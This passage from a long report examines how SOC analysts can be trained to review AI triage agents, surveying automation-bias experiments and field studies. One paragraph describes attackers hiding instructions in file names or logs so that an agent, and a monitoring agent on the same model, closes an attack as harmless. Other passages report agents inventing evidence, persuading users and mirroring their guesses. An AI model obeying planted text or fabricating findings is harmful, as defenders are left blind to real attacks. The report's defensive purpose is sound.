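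Outages are only a limited reason to keep manual skills. If the agent stops working for a day, 200 alerts at 13 minutes each would take about 43 hours, or more than five full shifts. A team that has shrunk to one or two reviewers couldn't do that, however skilled they were. They could still use good judgement to pick out the most dangerous alerts, but to get through long outages a SOC also needs spare staff or a second system.

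People also have a weaker claim than they once did to be better than agents at handling new kinds of attack. In the Cybersecurity Dive report, Chuvakin says that fighting the most advanced hackers is a human task because people still outsmart machines, but agents have improved a great deal since then. A new attack is also new to the analyst. Bainbridge made the same point about unknown faults in a plant, which operators cannot rehearse. They can only practise reasoning from what they know, and an analyst without such practice is unlikely to do better than a good agent.

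Manipulation is the best reason to keep some people who can investigate without the agent. An attacker can hide an instruction to treat the activity as harmless in something the agent will read, such as a file name or log entry. The agent's average error rate is then little reassurance, because the attacker has chosen the case in which it fails and can repeat the trick. Dennis Xu of Gartner has proposed using agents to monitor other agents, which may catch many errors. But if both agents run on the same model, the same hidden text may fool both, so someone has to read and understand the original records.

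Not every analyst needs to be able to check an agent's work. A large SOC could keep a few experts, and a small one could hire them from a vendor when needed, much as Shoard expects. But the experts would still have to learn the trade somewhere, and those hired from a vendor would lack the local knowledge that helps a person notice what an agent has missed.

### Agents as teachers

Agents might train newcomers faster than the alert queue did. CSO Online's *The ‘manager of agents’* (2026) argues that AI raises tier 1 work from repetitive tasks to judgement and oversight. A junior who reads a good report sees a whole investigation in a few minutes, and can ask the agent why it ran each search without taking up a senior colleague's time. The market research company IDC (2026) describes checking AI's work as a distinct skill with large and lasting demand. But senior analysts learned that judgement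 partly by doing the repetitive tasks, so newcomers need another way to learn it.

Experiments on learning with AI have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a supervised test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, which would move an average person down to about the 34th percentile.

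In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains came mostly from people who used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. In the larger set of trials, the harm fell mostly on people who asked for solutions instead of hints. These patterns match what happened with Trio, but in these studies too, people chose how to use the AI, so telling a junior to ask for explanations might not produce the same benefit.

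The design of the tool may also matter. In a study based on the bar exam, *AI Cosmos* (2026) found that an AI environment built for learning produced immediate gains 0.56 standard deviations larger than those from an ordinary assistant (95% interval 0.10 to 1.05). Its advantage over a language model acting as a teacher was 0.34 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. An ordinary model set up to teach may therefore provide some of the benefit.

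A SOC agent normally starts from the opposite end, by giving the junior a finished verdict. A junior with a full queue has little time to ask how the agent reached it. Gartner's *AI’s Double-Edged Sword* predicts that AI will train and coach 40% of employees entering new roles by 2028, up from less than 5%. Gartner expects them to settle in faster but to have fewer chances to learn from experienced colleagues. In a SOC, those colleagues know which odd traffic is harmless and which mistakes the agent has made before.

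## What experiments show about training

Good training should make analysts reject more of an agent's wrong verdicts without rejecting many more of its correct ones. A course that only teaches suspicion can increase both kinds of rejection. In the earlier example, an analyst reviewed 200 verdicts, accepted six of the agent's ten errors and wrongly rejected five correct verdicts. If the analyst accepts only three errors after a course but wrongly rejects 20 correct verdicts, the number of right decisions falls from 189 to 177. At 13 minutes each, the 15 extra needless investigations take more than three hours. A SOC with enough time might accept that to stop three more attacks. Few experiments on training measure both how often analysts accept wrong verdicts and how often they reject correct ones.

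### Practice with an aid that fails

The most useful experiments come from Dietrich Manzey's laboratory at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which normally kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits automatically. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so every check took a click that the researchers could count. The aid was much simpler than a language model, but the task resembles reviewing an agent's report, because the conclusion comes first and the evidence is a few clicks away.

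*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) describes an earlier experiment in which some participants saw wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid might fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the system more often while the aid was reporting no fault.

The reported benefit was that people checked more, but checking does not guarantee that they reject wrong advice. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that across the laboratory's early experiments, between 20% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis after the aid had worked well for some time.

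Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tested the opposite failure, in which the aid misses a real fault. They recruited 24 students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. Everyone spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, they practised with the aid for an hour, after the researchers warned them all that it could fail and that they should cross-check the system. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten practice faults. The experimenter gave feedback every 20 minutes, so these participants knew about the misses.

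All participants then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth, which was the last.

| | Only warned about failures | Had also seen the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
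| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Seeing two misses during practice helped people notice the first missed fault much more than the warning alone, which did little. The groups were tiny (the first pair of percentages fits eight people out of ten and two out of eleven), but the difference was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

By the second missed fault, people who had only received a warning did nearly as well as the others. They had apparently learned the same lesson on the job, but only after missing a fault. SOC analysts can't count on learning this way, because they may never find out that the agent closed an alert about a real attack.

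Seeing the aid miss faults did not make people less likely to follow its wrong diagnosis. They seem to have treated its alarms and diagnoses as separate functions and lost confidence only in the alarms, which they had seen fail. During the first nine faults, when the aid's diagnoses were right, the people who later caught the wrong diagnosis opened 89% of the relevant readings, while those who followed it opened 49%.

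If SOC analysts react the same way, practice with flawed reports may make them read the agent's five daily reports more carefully but not make them sample the 195 alerts it closed. Training would need to include wrongly closed attacks as well as flawed reports.

### One early failure at work

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports a larger experiment, in which seeing a wrong diagnosis did make people less likely to follow another wrong one later. The researchers randomly assigned 88 engineering students to four groups. For half of the students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. Everyone then handled either five or 20 correctly diagnosed faults before the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end.

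Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (5%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 30 percentage points, so the benefit could be small or very large. Reichenbach and colleagues had reported on the same 88 students at a conference two years earlier, so the two publications count as one experiment.

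The early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. Among students who worked for two hours, those who had seen the failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take measurably longer. Their trust ratings fell sharply after the failure and then slowly recovered, but they kept checking. An analyst who reports trusting the agent again may still be careful, so a trust survey alone isn't enough for a SOC to judge whether training has worn off.

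The Berlin researchers reported how often students followed wrong diagnoses, but not how often they rejected correct ones. Their experiment therefore doesn't rule out the lasting distrust that Malamas and Koutras saw after early errors.

The students encountered the early failure during the work itself, so this is indirect evidence about training. Two hours is also short compared with the 400 working days that may pass between the real errors an analyst sees. A SOC would probably have to repeat the experience. It could do this by planting errors and telling analysts afterwards what they had missed, which would test the analysts as well as train them.

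### Opening the evidence without noticing it

Even people who check can miss what the evidence shows. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, 42 students used versions of the aid, and 18 of them followed its first wrong diagnosis. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading needed to recognize the error. Of the 14 students who worked without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the readings were not especially hard to interpret.

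In the 88-student experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, then asked what the readings had been. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary checks and five had done them all. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was much too low.

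The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In the earlier experiment, students who caught the error spent longer on readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it moved through the readings at their usual speed. Analysts taught to open the logs before every approval could likewise open them without taking in the contents. In a training exercise, they could instead write down what the log should contain if the agent is right, and only then open it. Nobody tested this in Berlin, but it would at least make a mismatch harder to overlook.

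In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which they found in novices and experts alike. The 88-student experiment only partly contradicts this conclusion. Two students who had seen the aid fail still followed its wrong diagnosis, but a drop from 20% to 5% would be valuable in a SOC. The experiment gives more support to their doubts about instructions, because some students followed the wrong diagnosis even though the researchers had told all 88 to cross-check every one.

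### General courses on AI

A general AI course covers what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output. Doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training still did much worse when a model's advice was wrong, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In this trial, held in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

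Three other doctors, who did not know which recommendations each participant had received, scored the reasoning. Participants given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with error-free recommendations and 76.1% in the group with flawed ones.

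If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of those, more than the average loss across all cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice may have been larger still.

The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained doctors for comparison. The preregistered plan for *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025) required every doctor to complete the training before taking part. The course could have halved the damage or made no difference. The trial does show that 20 hours of instruction was not enough to protect these doctors.

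Some of the gap may also be unrelated to blind trust. The doctors with error-free advice had good help on all six cases. The others had it on only three, so even a doctor who spotted and ignored every error would have had to solve the other three alone. A group without AI would have shown how much of the gap came from missing help and how much from misleading advice.

To measure the value of the course, researchers would have to assign people to it at random, then give some people in each group flawed advice and others correct advice. Two related trials leave the question open because all the doctors in them had already received AI training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested the effect of access to a model among 60 doctors. In a trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral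 Nudges* found that accuracy cues on the screen improved scores, so the training had left room for improvement.

Some educators are adding practice to the lectures. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a purpose-built application with a chatbot to work on a diagnosis. According to the paper, there has been little testing of automation bias in students at this stage.

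### Playing the part of a language model

A different approach teaches people how a model learns to produce its answers. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, a tutorial in which the user plays a language model in training. Users first predict the next word of a text, then imitate sample answers to questions, and finally choose which of two acceptable replies earns the higher reward. A score gets better or worse after each choice. The tutorial also includes examples of stereotypes and of the emotional and personalised appeals that models can use to persuade people.

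The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to LLMimic or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then dealt with an AI agent that tried to influence them in one of three ways: it asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, tried to extract money for no particular cause, or promoted certain hotels as "featured" while helping to book a room.

LLMimic raised self-reported AI literacy from 51.4 to 55.2 on a scale from 10 to 70. This moderate improvement in how much people thought they knew doesn't necessarily mean that they behaved differently. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because the video also discussed the technology's limits.

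Behaviour did change, though. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after LLMimic, which is a smaller effect than a 42% drop in the number of people persuaded. For example, if the agent persuaded half of the people who watched the video, it would persuade about 37% of those who used LLMimic, although anything from 26% to 49% would fit the data.

Resisting persuasion is only sometimes right. Giving to Save the Children is not a mistake, and an analyst who resists a correct verdict wastes time. LLMimic may have done more than make people refuse. Among participants who agreed to pay, those who had used it gave more on average to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 against $61). But these averages exclude everyone who refused, so the differences could reflect who agreed to pay as much as any improvement in judgement.

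The result matters for analysts because language models' reports are persuasive even when they are wrong. But the participants had no logs to check and, in two of the three situations, no correct answer to find. Fan and colleagues also tested them straight after the tutorial, so it is unclear whether the effect would last until the next shift.

### Teaching people where the model fails

Training can also give people specific rules about when to doubt a model. One method sorts a model's past answers into groups, finds the groups with many errors, and teaches users a rule such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable". *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examined why an earlier attempt at this by Mozannar and colleagues had helped people use an image-recognition model but not a language model.

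A rule is worth teaching if it covers many of the model's errors but not too many of its correct answers. Stringham and colleagues measure this with two ratios.

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

Suppose a SOC rechecks 10,000 of its agent's verdicts and finds 40 errors, 12 of them among 60 alerts about Cloudflare tunnels. A rule to check all tunnel alerts has a coverage of 30% (12 ÷ 40). Its error ratio is 0.25 (12 ÷ 48), because the agent got 12 tunnel alerts wrong and 48 right. Analysts who follow the rule could catch those 12 errors by checking fewer than 1% of alerts.

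Such groups may become scarcer as models improve. Stringham and colleagues looked for groups of school mathematics problems with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one answer in three wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while the stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user who learned to recognize that group perfectly would get no warning about the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors.

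Both models are old, and two are too few to establish a trend. Still, a SOC agent that is wrong once in 2,000 verdicts is unlikely to have many alert types on which it fails a third of the time. Stringham and colleagues accept that lower thresholds may be necessary for very accurate models or high-stakes work. Analysts would also need new rules whenever a vendor replaced the underlying model.

In the team's user study, people who learned the failure patterns became better at predicting when the model would be wrong. The combined accuracy of person and model had shown no such benefit. Stringham and colleagues argue that combined accuracy is a poor test of this training, because someone can know that a model is bad at algebra and still be unable to solve the equation. In the earlier formula for when to check, the training improves people's estimate of p, the chance of an error, but not d, their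 ability to recognise one.

Better estimates of p would still be useful in a SOC where junior analysts can ask a senior colleague. A junior who knows that the agent is unreliable on tunnel traffic can pass those alerts on. Without a senior colleague, the junior will doubt the right alerts but still not know what to do with them.

### When a little training backfires

A short introduction to AI may make people more likely to over-rely on it. In a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, Boston Consulting Group consultants worked on a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. About 84% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with about 70% of those who had GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short overview of prompting. The overview may have made people more confident in the tool or better at getting convincing answers from it. GPT-4 is long out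 of date, so the experiment is mainly a warning that training in how to use a model does not teach people to judge its answers.

People who know a little about AI can also over-rely on it more than people who know nothing. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify a military target, showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. The study compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it can't show that a beginner's course would make anyone over-rely.

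Later work with the same task suggests that more extensive education is associated with better judgement. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgement and had better-calibrated trust in the algorithm. All West Point cadets learn about AI and military decision-making and can expect to use such systems in combat.

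That expectation could explain the result just as well as the teaching. The academy also selects its students, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets it invited completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

Training in prompting is not always harmful, and its content seems to matter. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) compared general training in prompting with training focused on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. The 60 participants ranked items in survival exercises, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after receiving one of the two kinds of training.

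Participants' mistakes spread into the assistant's advice, which then made their final rankings worse. After the training, the assistant copied wrong rankings less often and gave better advice, but mistakes still spread. Similarly, if an analyst asks an agent, "This is just the nightly backup, isn't it?", the agent may repeat the guess and add convincing reasons for it. Training can teach the analyst to ask a neutral question, but Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that prompting skills and AI literacy may not be enough by themselves to make AI advice independent of the user's errors.

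### Which training has the best evidence

Practice with failures has the most direct evidence, because researchers randomly chose who saw a failure and then counted how many people missed the next one.

| Training | Effect on reliance | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with silent failures | 18% missed the next one, against 80% with only a warning | 23 students, and no effect on following wrong diagnoses |
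| One wrong diagnosis early in the work | 5% followed a later one, against 20% | Students tested within two hours |
| Playing the part of a model | 42% lower odds of being persuaded | Did not test whether people catch errors |
| Rules about where a model fails | Better predictions of its errors | No gain in combined accuracy |
| General AI course of 20 hours | Unknown | Every doctor took the course |
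| Short overview of prompting | About 60% correct, against 70% without it | One task and an old model |

A SOC that can provide only one kind of training therefore has most reason to choose practice with feedback on cases where its agent has failed. The experiments by Jones and colleagues also support giving feedback. General courses may still help, for instance by explaining why a fluent report can be wrong, but nobody should expect them to make analysts catch errors.

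None of these experiments followed SOC analysts working with agents. No published trial appears to have trained such analysts to supervise an agent and tested them again weeks or months later. If training cut the share of analysts who accept a planted error from 20% to 5%, as an early failure did in Berlin, a trial with one error per person would need about 75 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Cloud Security Alliance's benchmark study was about that size. It would be harder to keep the participants for six months and plant new errors at the end.

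## Is missing training the cause? Tools, workload and incentives compared

The case for reskilling analysts rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Agents change the analyst's job from investigating alerts to reviewing conclusions.
2. Reviewing takes skills that the old job did not fully teach.
3. Working beside an agent does not teach those skills either.
4. Analysts who lack them approve blindly or withdraw from the work.

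If all four hold, training should help. It still might not be the main remedy, because well-trained analysts may also approve the agent's work blindly when the tool makes checking slow or their manager rewards speed.

### Objections to the argument

Agents may lead analysts to investigate more in the cases that matter. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that security analysts with an agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails than analysts without one. But the agent in that trial normally closes the emails it judges harmless before anyone sees them. Analysts then investigate a few cases in more depth and most cases not at all, so their job does change, but not uniformly.

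The claim that reviewing takes new skills is more doubtful, since reviewing draws on much of the same knowledge as investigating by hand. The counterargument is that a reviewer starts with a persuasive conclusion and has to work out what is missing. Bono's trial partly supports this, because analysts with the agent often missed an attack that the agent had labelled harmless, while analysts without it usually recognised the attack.

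Analysts learn some things from working with an agent, such as how to write instructions that produce better reports. But they don't learn to tell when the reports are wrong, because that requires feedback, and a wrongly closed alert rarely provides any.

Many experiments on automation bias used people who had little reason to care about the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Most of the nine tested online workers, or experts on tasks unlike their usual work. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker evidence or none.

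Experts can still make serious mistakes at their own job, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than a good SOC agent should have. Skill gave the radiologists some protection, so training may help, but skill alone was clearly not enough.

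### Analysts who could recognise the attack unaided

Bono's trial comes closest to separating missing skill from other causes. Bono, who works for Microsoft, recruited 167 outside security analysts and had each sort 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono randomly assigned 52 analysts to work alone and 56 to see the verdict and reasoning of Microsoft's agent. The others got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent was involved.

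The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each queue, one attack labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious. Analysts with the agent knew that its malicious verdicts were correct about 80% of the time and its harmless verdicts about 95% of the time.

| Email | Analysts right, without the agent | Analysts right, with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that the agent called malicious | 82% | 88% |
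| Harmless email that the agent called harmless | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless email that the agent called malicious | 52% | 46% |
| Attack that the agent called harmless | 83% | 54% |

The agent's "harmless" labels made analysts much better at clearing harmless emails but much worse at catching the attack it had missed. Analysts with the agent also saw the emails it had labelled malicious first, so the missed attack always came later in their queue, which may explain a little of why they caught it less often.

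Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts of "malicious", because the difference in the third row could be due to chance. But with just over 50 people in each group, the trial could have missed a true difference of 20 points or more.

The way analysts were paid may explain much of the result. They earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. An analyst who knew only that the agent's harmless verdicts were 95% reliable could expect 0.95 points for agreeing and 0.2 (0.05 × 4) for disagreeing. Speed also counted as much as accuracy towards pay. Agreeing after a quick look therefore made financial sense, however skilled the analyst was. In a SOC, by contrast, a missed attack can cost thousands of times as much as a needless check.

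Because analysts mostly agree when the agent judges an email harmless, Bono recommends letting it close those emails without review, which saves a great deal of time. But 54% of analysts caught the attack that the agent missed, and none would have if the agent had closed the email without review. The recommendation makes sense only if the agent misses few attacks, or if the SOC rechecks a sample of the emails the agent closes.

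### Fourteen months in a university SOC

Analysts in a working SOC looked more careful. In the last four months of their fourteen-month field study, Banstola and colleagues offered their agent to analysts who had worked there for at least six months and whom the managers considered experienced. The researchers briefed them on the agent's abilities, limits and data sources, and told them to treat its output as support for their own decisions. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

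Analysts reused the agent's text in 98 of their closing reports (91%), including 35 where they kept it word for word. They agreed with its verdict in only 72 cases (67%) and kept its recommended action in 74 (69%), so they often accepted its evidence but not its judgement.

Analysts also caught some errors. One alert linked to a page about a password-stealing program as background on the type of traffic involved. The agent reported the program as if it had found it on the computer, and the analyst closed the alert as harmless. In another case, the agent listed a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. Nothing in the report marked the address as invented, and the analyst found out only by asking where it had come from. On 12 tickets, analysts filled in details by hand, such as the device or user, because the agent's searches had found nothing.

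When analysts changed the agent's verdict, they nearly always downgraded the alert. They closed 33 alerts as harmless, including seven that the agent had called malicious and 26 that it had called uncertain, and raised only two from uncertain to malicious. The published counts also imply that they accepted all 38 of its harmless verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but nobody rechecked them independently. The study therefore provides no example of an analyst catching an attack that the agent had called harmless, which is the most dangerous kind of error and one that analysts in Bono's trial often missed.

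### Screenshots and editable instructions

The university analysts hardly used the agent at first. It reported its lookup results accurately as text, but they didn't want to rely on it. One insisted on repeating every query by hand, which removed the point of having an agent. The researchers then made the software visit each web page it consulted and attach a screenshot. The language model could produce only text, so it could not fake the image.

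Analysts used the agent on three tickets in the four weeks before that change and on 105 afterwards. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those later reports. The agent's share of the SOC's tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four. Banstola and colleagues conclude that adoption depends on whether analysts can confirm a result without redoing the work. However, three tickets are too few for a firm comparison, and analysts may have started using the agent because their colleagues did.

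A screenshot lets an analyst quickly confirm that a lookup returned what the report states, but not that the agent made the right lookups. In the SteamCleanup case, a screenshot would have confirmed that 17 of 95 antivirus engines flagged the server, but it wouldn't have shown that nobody had checked which program was running on the suspect machine. An analyst who sees a report full of genuine screenshots might even be less likely to ask what wasn't checked.

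Analysts could also edit the agent's standing instructions, including the order of its searches, when to stop pursuing a lead, and the layout of its reports. On the 55 tickets where they used their own instructions, the final report was typically 98% similar to the agent's draft, compared with 70% on 38 tickets that used the original instructions. The researchers take this as a sign that analysts are more comfortable trusting an agent they have shaped. However, analysts who wrote the instructions got reports in their own style, which left less to edit, and they may have checked less. The similarity score can't distinguish these explanations.

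Conditions at the university favoured careful review. Analysts chose whether to use the agent and on which tickets, signed the final report, and had the agent's builders nearby to help. The agent was not officially approved, so analysts used it at their own risk, which probably made them more cautious, as Banstola and colleagues acknowledge. Official approval might weaken that caution, because analysts could then assume somebody else had vetted the agent. By the final weeks, one analyst no longer worked tickets without it.

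The study covers one university, and the people who built the agent also evaluated it. The records show what analysts changed but not how carefully they read what they left unchanged. Experience, a briefing, visible evidence and personal responsibility were all present, so any of them could have kept the analysts careful.

### Less reliance or better-judged reliance

A change to the screen, like a course that only teaches suspicion, can make people follow an AI less without helping them decide when to follow it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) looks at cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. It measures how often people switch when the AI is right and how often they keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong.

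Suppose an analyst and an agent disagree on 40 alerts, and each is right about 20.

| | Switches when the agent is right | Keeps own answer when the agent is wrong | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 24 of 40 |
| Less reliance | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 24 of 40 |
| Better-judged reliance | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 28 of 40 |

In a study that reported only the middle column, the last two rows would look equally successful. The less reliant analyst might still be preferable if missed attacks do far more harm than false alarms, but a SOC can get that result by telling everyone to escalate more.

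### Deciding before seeing the answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known attempt to slow people down. The researchers showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing it.

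When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its answer immediately chose the wrong ingredient it had named 64% of the time, compared with 48% for participants whom the design slowed down. The share of correct choices was 8% in the first group and 27% in the second, still well below the 49% that people achieved on the same questions without AI.

Across all questions, though, the two groups found the right ingredient about equally often (56% and 57%). This suggests the slower designs made people do slightly worse when the AI was right, which means much of the gain came from relying on the AI less. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

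The experiment used a simple task and an AI far weaker than current agents. But participants' dislike of the slower designs still matters in a SOC, where analysts use the same tool every day and may find ways around steps that slow them down. Analysts would more readily accept having to record a first verdict for a few high-stakes alerts than for every report.

### Warnings, sources, explanations and confidence

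General warnings are easy to add, but they seem to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors and found the weakest and most mixed results for general warnings. In one trial, medical students who saw the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no warning.

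*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that left people to work out the answer for themselves. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions among the 400 participants, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

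People may follow an automated aid even when they distrust it. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a simulated flight task in which students knew that their aid could fail and that their instruments were always accurate. They thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Yet on average they followed about four of its six wrong instructions. More warnings would hardly have helped, because the students already underestimated the aid's accuracy.

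*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that providing sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones, while explanations increased reliance on both. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, which an explanation may not do. But sources help only if they are real and relevant, and people can be reassured by links they never open.

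Contradictions within an explanation also helped people notice wrong answers. A SOC can't rely on this, because vendors work to remove contradictions from their agents' reports, including those with wrong conclusions.

Confidence figures have to be accurate and analysts have to know what to do with them. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give a rule for when an alert deserves further investigation:

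escalate if chance of attack ≥ cost of false alarm ÷ (cost of false alarm + cost of missed attack)

If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating an alert is 1 ÷ 11, or about a 9% chance of attack. An analyst who sees "20% chance of attack" may well close the alert because it is probably harmless, but should escalate it because 20% is above the threshold. Displaying the threshold beside the percentage would make this clear.

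Chowdhury and Tanvir found that misleading confidence displays led to more missed attacks, but they simulated the analysts instead of testing real ones. They assumed that an analyst with the misleading display would escalate an alert only when the model's confidence was at least 70%. More missed attacks follow almost automatically from that rule, so the result is better evidence about the rule than about how people behave.

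The screen also determines how much work it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. Many systems let an analyst approve with one click but require a written reason for a rejection. The reason is useful for the record, but requiring it only for rejections makes it easier to approve than to disagree.

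### Time pressure and speed targets

People rely on AI more when they have less time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology with 28 participants, the average weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means adopting the AI's answer fully, when participants were under time pressure. The rise was modest, and following advice more closely is not a mistake when the advice is good. Researchers consider the effect so well established that *Offloading Score* (2026) uses it to test a new measure of reliance, giving programmers either one hour or four for the same task.

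Training can't give analysts more time. Suppose an analyst must handle 20 verdicts an hour and a proper check takes six minutes. The analyst could check only ten of them, even by spending no time on the rest. A course that halved the time per check would solve the problem, at least in theory, but one that only persuaded the analyst to be more careful would leave them either falling behind or feeling guilty about the checks they skipped.

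A target for closing alerts quickly has a similar effect even when the queue is short, because the analyst gains nothing by checking in the spare time. The SOC sees the faster closures immediately but mostly doesn't see the errors a slower analyst would have caught.

Rewards for accuracy can help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers. In a further experiment, 853 participants could not choose whether to receive advice. Among those who received advice, money led to more correct answers, which suggests that they examined the advice more closely. But advice still made people less willing to admit they did not know. A SOC that wants analysts to report doubt has to treat "uncertain" as an acceptable verdict rather than as unfinished work.

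### Making analysts answer for their decisions

Accountability means expecting to justify one's decisions to somebody else. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reviewed earlier work and found only two published studies of accountability in people who supervise automation. In both studies, one of them by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), people who had to account for their performance did better. Nobody knew how long such effects last.

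Experienced professionals may respond differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tested pilots in simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable had no significant effect. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and strategies were more likely to double-check the automation. But more careful pilots may feel more accountable, so this doesn't show that a manager could get people to double-check by demanding it.

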